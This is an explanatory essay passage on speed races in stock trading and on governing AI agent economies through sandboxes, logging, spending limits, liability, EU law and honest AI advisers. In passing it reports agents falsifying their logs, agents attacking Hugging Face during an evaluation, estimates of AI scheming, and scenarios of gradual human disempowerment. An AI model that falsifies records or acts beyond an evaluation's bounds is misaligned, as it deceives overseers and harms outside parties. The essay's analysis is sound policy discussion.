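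Suppose a dealer offers 1,000 shares at $20.01, and news then makes each share worth $20.10. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while a rival tries to buy the shares. If the rival's message arrives a millionth of a second sooner, she makes $90, so both have a reason to spend heavily on speed. The dealer also has to charge other customers slightly more to cover such losses.

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction at a single price. The dealer's cancellation would nearly always arrive before the auction. The rival's speed would matter only if her message arrived just before the deadline and the dealer's just after it. If she were a millionth of a second faster, this would happen about once in 100,000 times, so her advantage would be worth less than a tenth of a cent each time news arrived. Even then, other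 traders could bid against her for the shares.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later studied the London Stock Exchange using records that included failed orders, which show who lost each race. Races for a large company's shares occurred about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. These findings support the diagnosis, but the exchange didn't try auctions.

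Venues that have slowed trading down have had mixed results:

- IEX, an American exchange, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second. It has survived since 2016 but handles only a few per cent of share trading. A rival exchange, NYSE American, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.
- Alpha, a Canadian exchange, delayed incoming orders in 2015 but let some dealers' offers skip the delay. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that this helped fast dealers on Alpha and raised trading costs elsewhere in Canada.
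- Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.
- Cboe's European exchange runs auctions that last up to a tenth of a second. They became popular in 2018, after the European Union limited trading in "dark pools", which hide orders from the public. Their growth is therefore weak evidence that traders want a slower market.

None of these venues tested whether people understood the market better. With ten auctions a second, each stock would have 234,000 auctions in a trading day, far too many for anyone to follow. Investigators would benefit more, because they wouldn't need to know the order in which messages arrived within an auction and could use less precise clocks. Auctions wouldn't prevent a crash like that of 2010 if hardly anybody wanted to buy. Ordinary traders would have to wait a little, and the fastest firms would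 lose much of their advantage. An exchange that adopted auctions alone could lose business to faster rivals.

### Sandboxes, names and logs for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose separating ag

 economies from the human economy in what they call sandboxes. They classify agent economies by whether people designed them or they grew by accident, and by their permeability, or how easily money and disruption can pass into the human economy. They expect an accidental and highly permeable economy if nobody intervenes. In a designed economy, people might give each user's agents the same amount of an internal currency and let the agents bid for scarce resources.

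Suppose agents trade computing time for credits, and the operator limits conversions of credits into real money to $50,000 an hour. A fault might drive the credits' value up to billions of dollars, but if staff took three hours to notice, no more than $150,000 could leave the market. Staff could contain the fault without understanding it, then study it afterwards without having to rescue anyone.

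A shopping agent has to spend real money in real shops, so it can't do much useful work in a tightly sealed sandbox. But each connection to the outside economy lets some harm escape. Microsoft's simulated market was safe largely because no money or food changed hands. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. Whoever controls the connections could also charge high fees, favour its own agents and watch every trade.

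A less drastic proposal is to give every agent an identity that links it to a responsible person or firm, and to log what it does. There is a precedent in finance, where European trading firms have had to record since 2018 which algorithm decided on a trade and which one carried it out. If German petrol stations had to record whether software set their prices, Assad and colleagues wouldn't have had to guess which stations used it. But registering agents wouldn't have shown who wrote Moltbook's posts, because a registered agent can still post its owner's words.

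Some of the agents that METR investigated had falsified their logs, so the shop or the payment company should keep its own log for investigators to compare with the agent's. Even accurate logs show what an agent did much better than they show why it did it.

The audit trail's history suggests that privacy would be a serious obstacle. A log of everything a family's agents buy would reveal illnesses, debts and beliefs. Leaving out names would make the log safer but less useful for tracing who was responsible. Identifying agents could also strengthen large companies, because a big shop could admit only agents from a few well-known developers.

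### Spending limits and liability

A spending limit is the consumer's version of a broker's pre-trade limit. It needs careful design, since an agent limited to $50 per purchase can still spend $1,000 in 20 purchases. Both limits are also weak when many agents act together. If a million customers each let an agent spend $200, the agents could spend $200 million on one product in an afternoon. Agents that run on the same model might well choose the same product. No customer would lose more than she had agreed to risk, but the seller's pricing program would receive a misleading signal about what people want.

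Making principals liable for the harm their agents do gives them a reason to check the agents' work, as in the contract example based on Catalini and colleagues' model, but doesn't make the work easier to check. To preserve that incentive, liability shouldn't depend on what the principal knew, or firms could gain by not reading their agents' notes.

Liability also works badly when the damage could exceed what the firm owns. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets uses an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its $1 million. Its expected loss is therefore $1,000 a year, so it won't pay $5,000 a year for a check that would prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to cover the full amount would charge far more than $5,000 unless the firm paid for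 the check. Large firms could probably insure their agents for less than new firms with no safety record could.

### Gaps in European law

The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024 and is the broadest law on AI, but its drafters didn't have agents in mind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't automatically high-risk. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain products or systems intended for one of eight listed areas. The list includes software that assesses whether people can repay a loan, but not software that sets petrol prices, chooses a carrier or buys a water filter. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

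The law also assigns separate duties to the developer of a model, the company that builds a product with it and the organisation that uses the product. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each party to know what the others are doing. They think legal checks on one model or product at a time will miss harm that arises only once agents are deployed, such as the price spiral.

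The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but companies use agents so that nobody has to supervise each step. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that regulators monitor too intermittently to oversee agents, and that national authorities and the EU's AI Office could disagree about who should act. They base their analysis mostly on the text of the law and the EU's arrangements for enforcing it. Since the high-risk duties haven't taken effect, nobody knows how regulators will use them. Other laws, including those on financial trading and competition, may cover some of what the Act leaves out.

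### Asking an honest AI to explain the economy

All these measures restrict software or record what it does, but AI could also explain what is happening. Commenting on the post that presented Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people would ask AI systems what was likely to happen under different ways of running a company or a country. If honest advisers warned that one way would leave people powerless, they would choose another. He found it hard to believe that shareholders, directors and politicians would have such advisers and never ask them about the likely outcomes.

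This is the only proposal here that could give people much understanding of the system as a whole. An adviser could read millions of contracts and describe a pattern that no person has time to find. METR's investigators worked this way and got useful but unreliable results.

Kulveit asked in reply who "we" would be. He thinks companies and governments will shape AI systems to serve the institution, which even a chief executive or prime minister often serves more than directs. An ordinary customer may have an adviser too, but it may not be a good one, and she may not notice the difference, just as the people in Anthropic's trial market didn't. Greenblatt expects good advice to become very cheap, which would narrow the gap, but a cheap adviser still couldn't explain a company's plans without access to its records.

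People would also need a way to check the advice. Another sceptic, Fabien Roger, thought developers could probably prevent serious lying if they wanted to, but still put the chance of scheming at perhaps 20% for AI systems able to replace people. A user could compare advisers from different developers, though they may share the same blind spots, or ask an adviser for predictions she can test. If it blames two pricing programs for the price spiral and predicts that a $45 ceiling on one of them will stop it, she can impose the ceiling and see whether the spiral stops. An explanation of the whole economy would be harder to test.

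People may ignore even honest advisers. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have advised him against price controls. Byrnes also suspects that people will choose advisers who don't challenge their beliefs. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is less worried that people will refuse to listen. He expects people to notice that AI systems are biased but still consider them the most trustworthy source available, much as they treat Wikipedia.

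Another commenter responded to the point about low demand for advice by saying that not everyone has to listen. If only 1% of people took good advice, they could still preserve some human influence over the future, though perhaps only a hundredth of what people might otherwise have had, and a small minority would hold it.

The hardest problem is that people might not be able to act on what they learned. One commenter imagined two competing teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The commenter predicted that the first team would win but its people would lose power. Greenblatt, like Davidson, thought people could safely let AI make the decisions as long as they kept the right to spend the profits. He also thought individuals' ordinary desire to keep their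 power would do much to preserve it, even if they didn't cooperate with each other.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), one of the paper's authors compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives who understand what is happening, but the city keeps raising taxes on the forest and bidding for the land, until even monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. The author wasn't certain that things would go this way, and thought it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. The monkeys also start with very little power, whereas people today still own the companies and elect the governments.

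Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking a trustworthy AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, but only as a fallback, because people might take irreversible steps before they ask. This is a good reason to ask early. An adviser's warning is much more useful to a company that can still run without its agents than to one that has lost the staff who knew how to run it.
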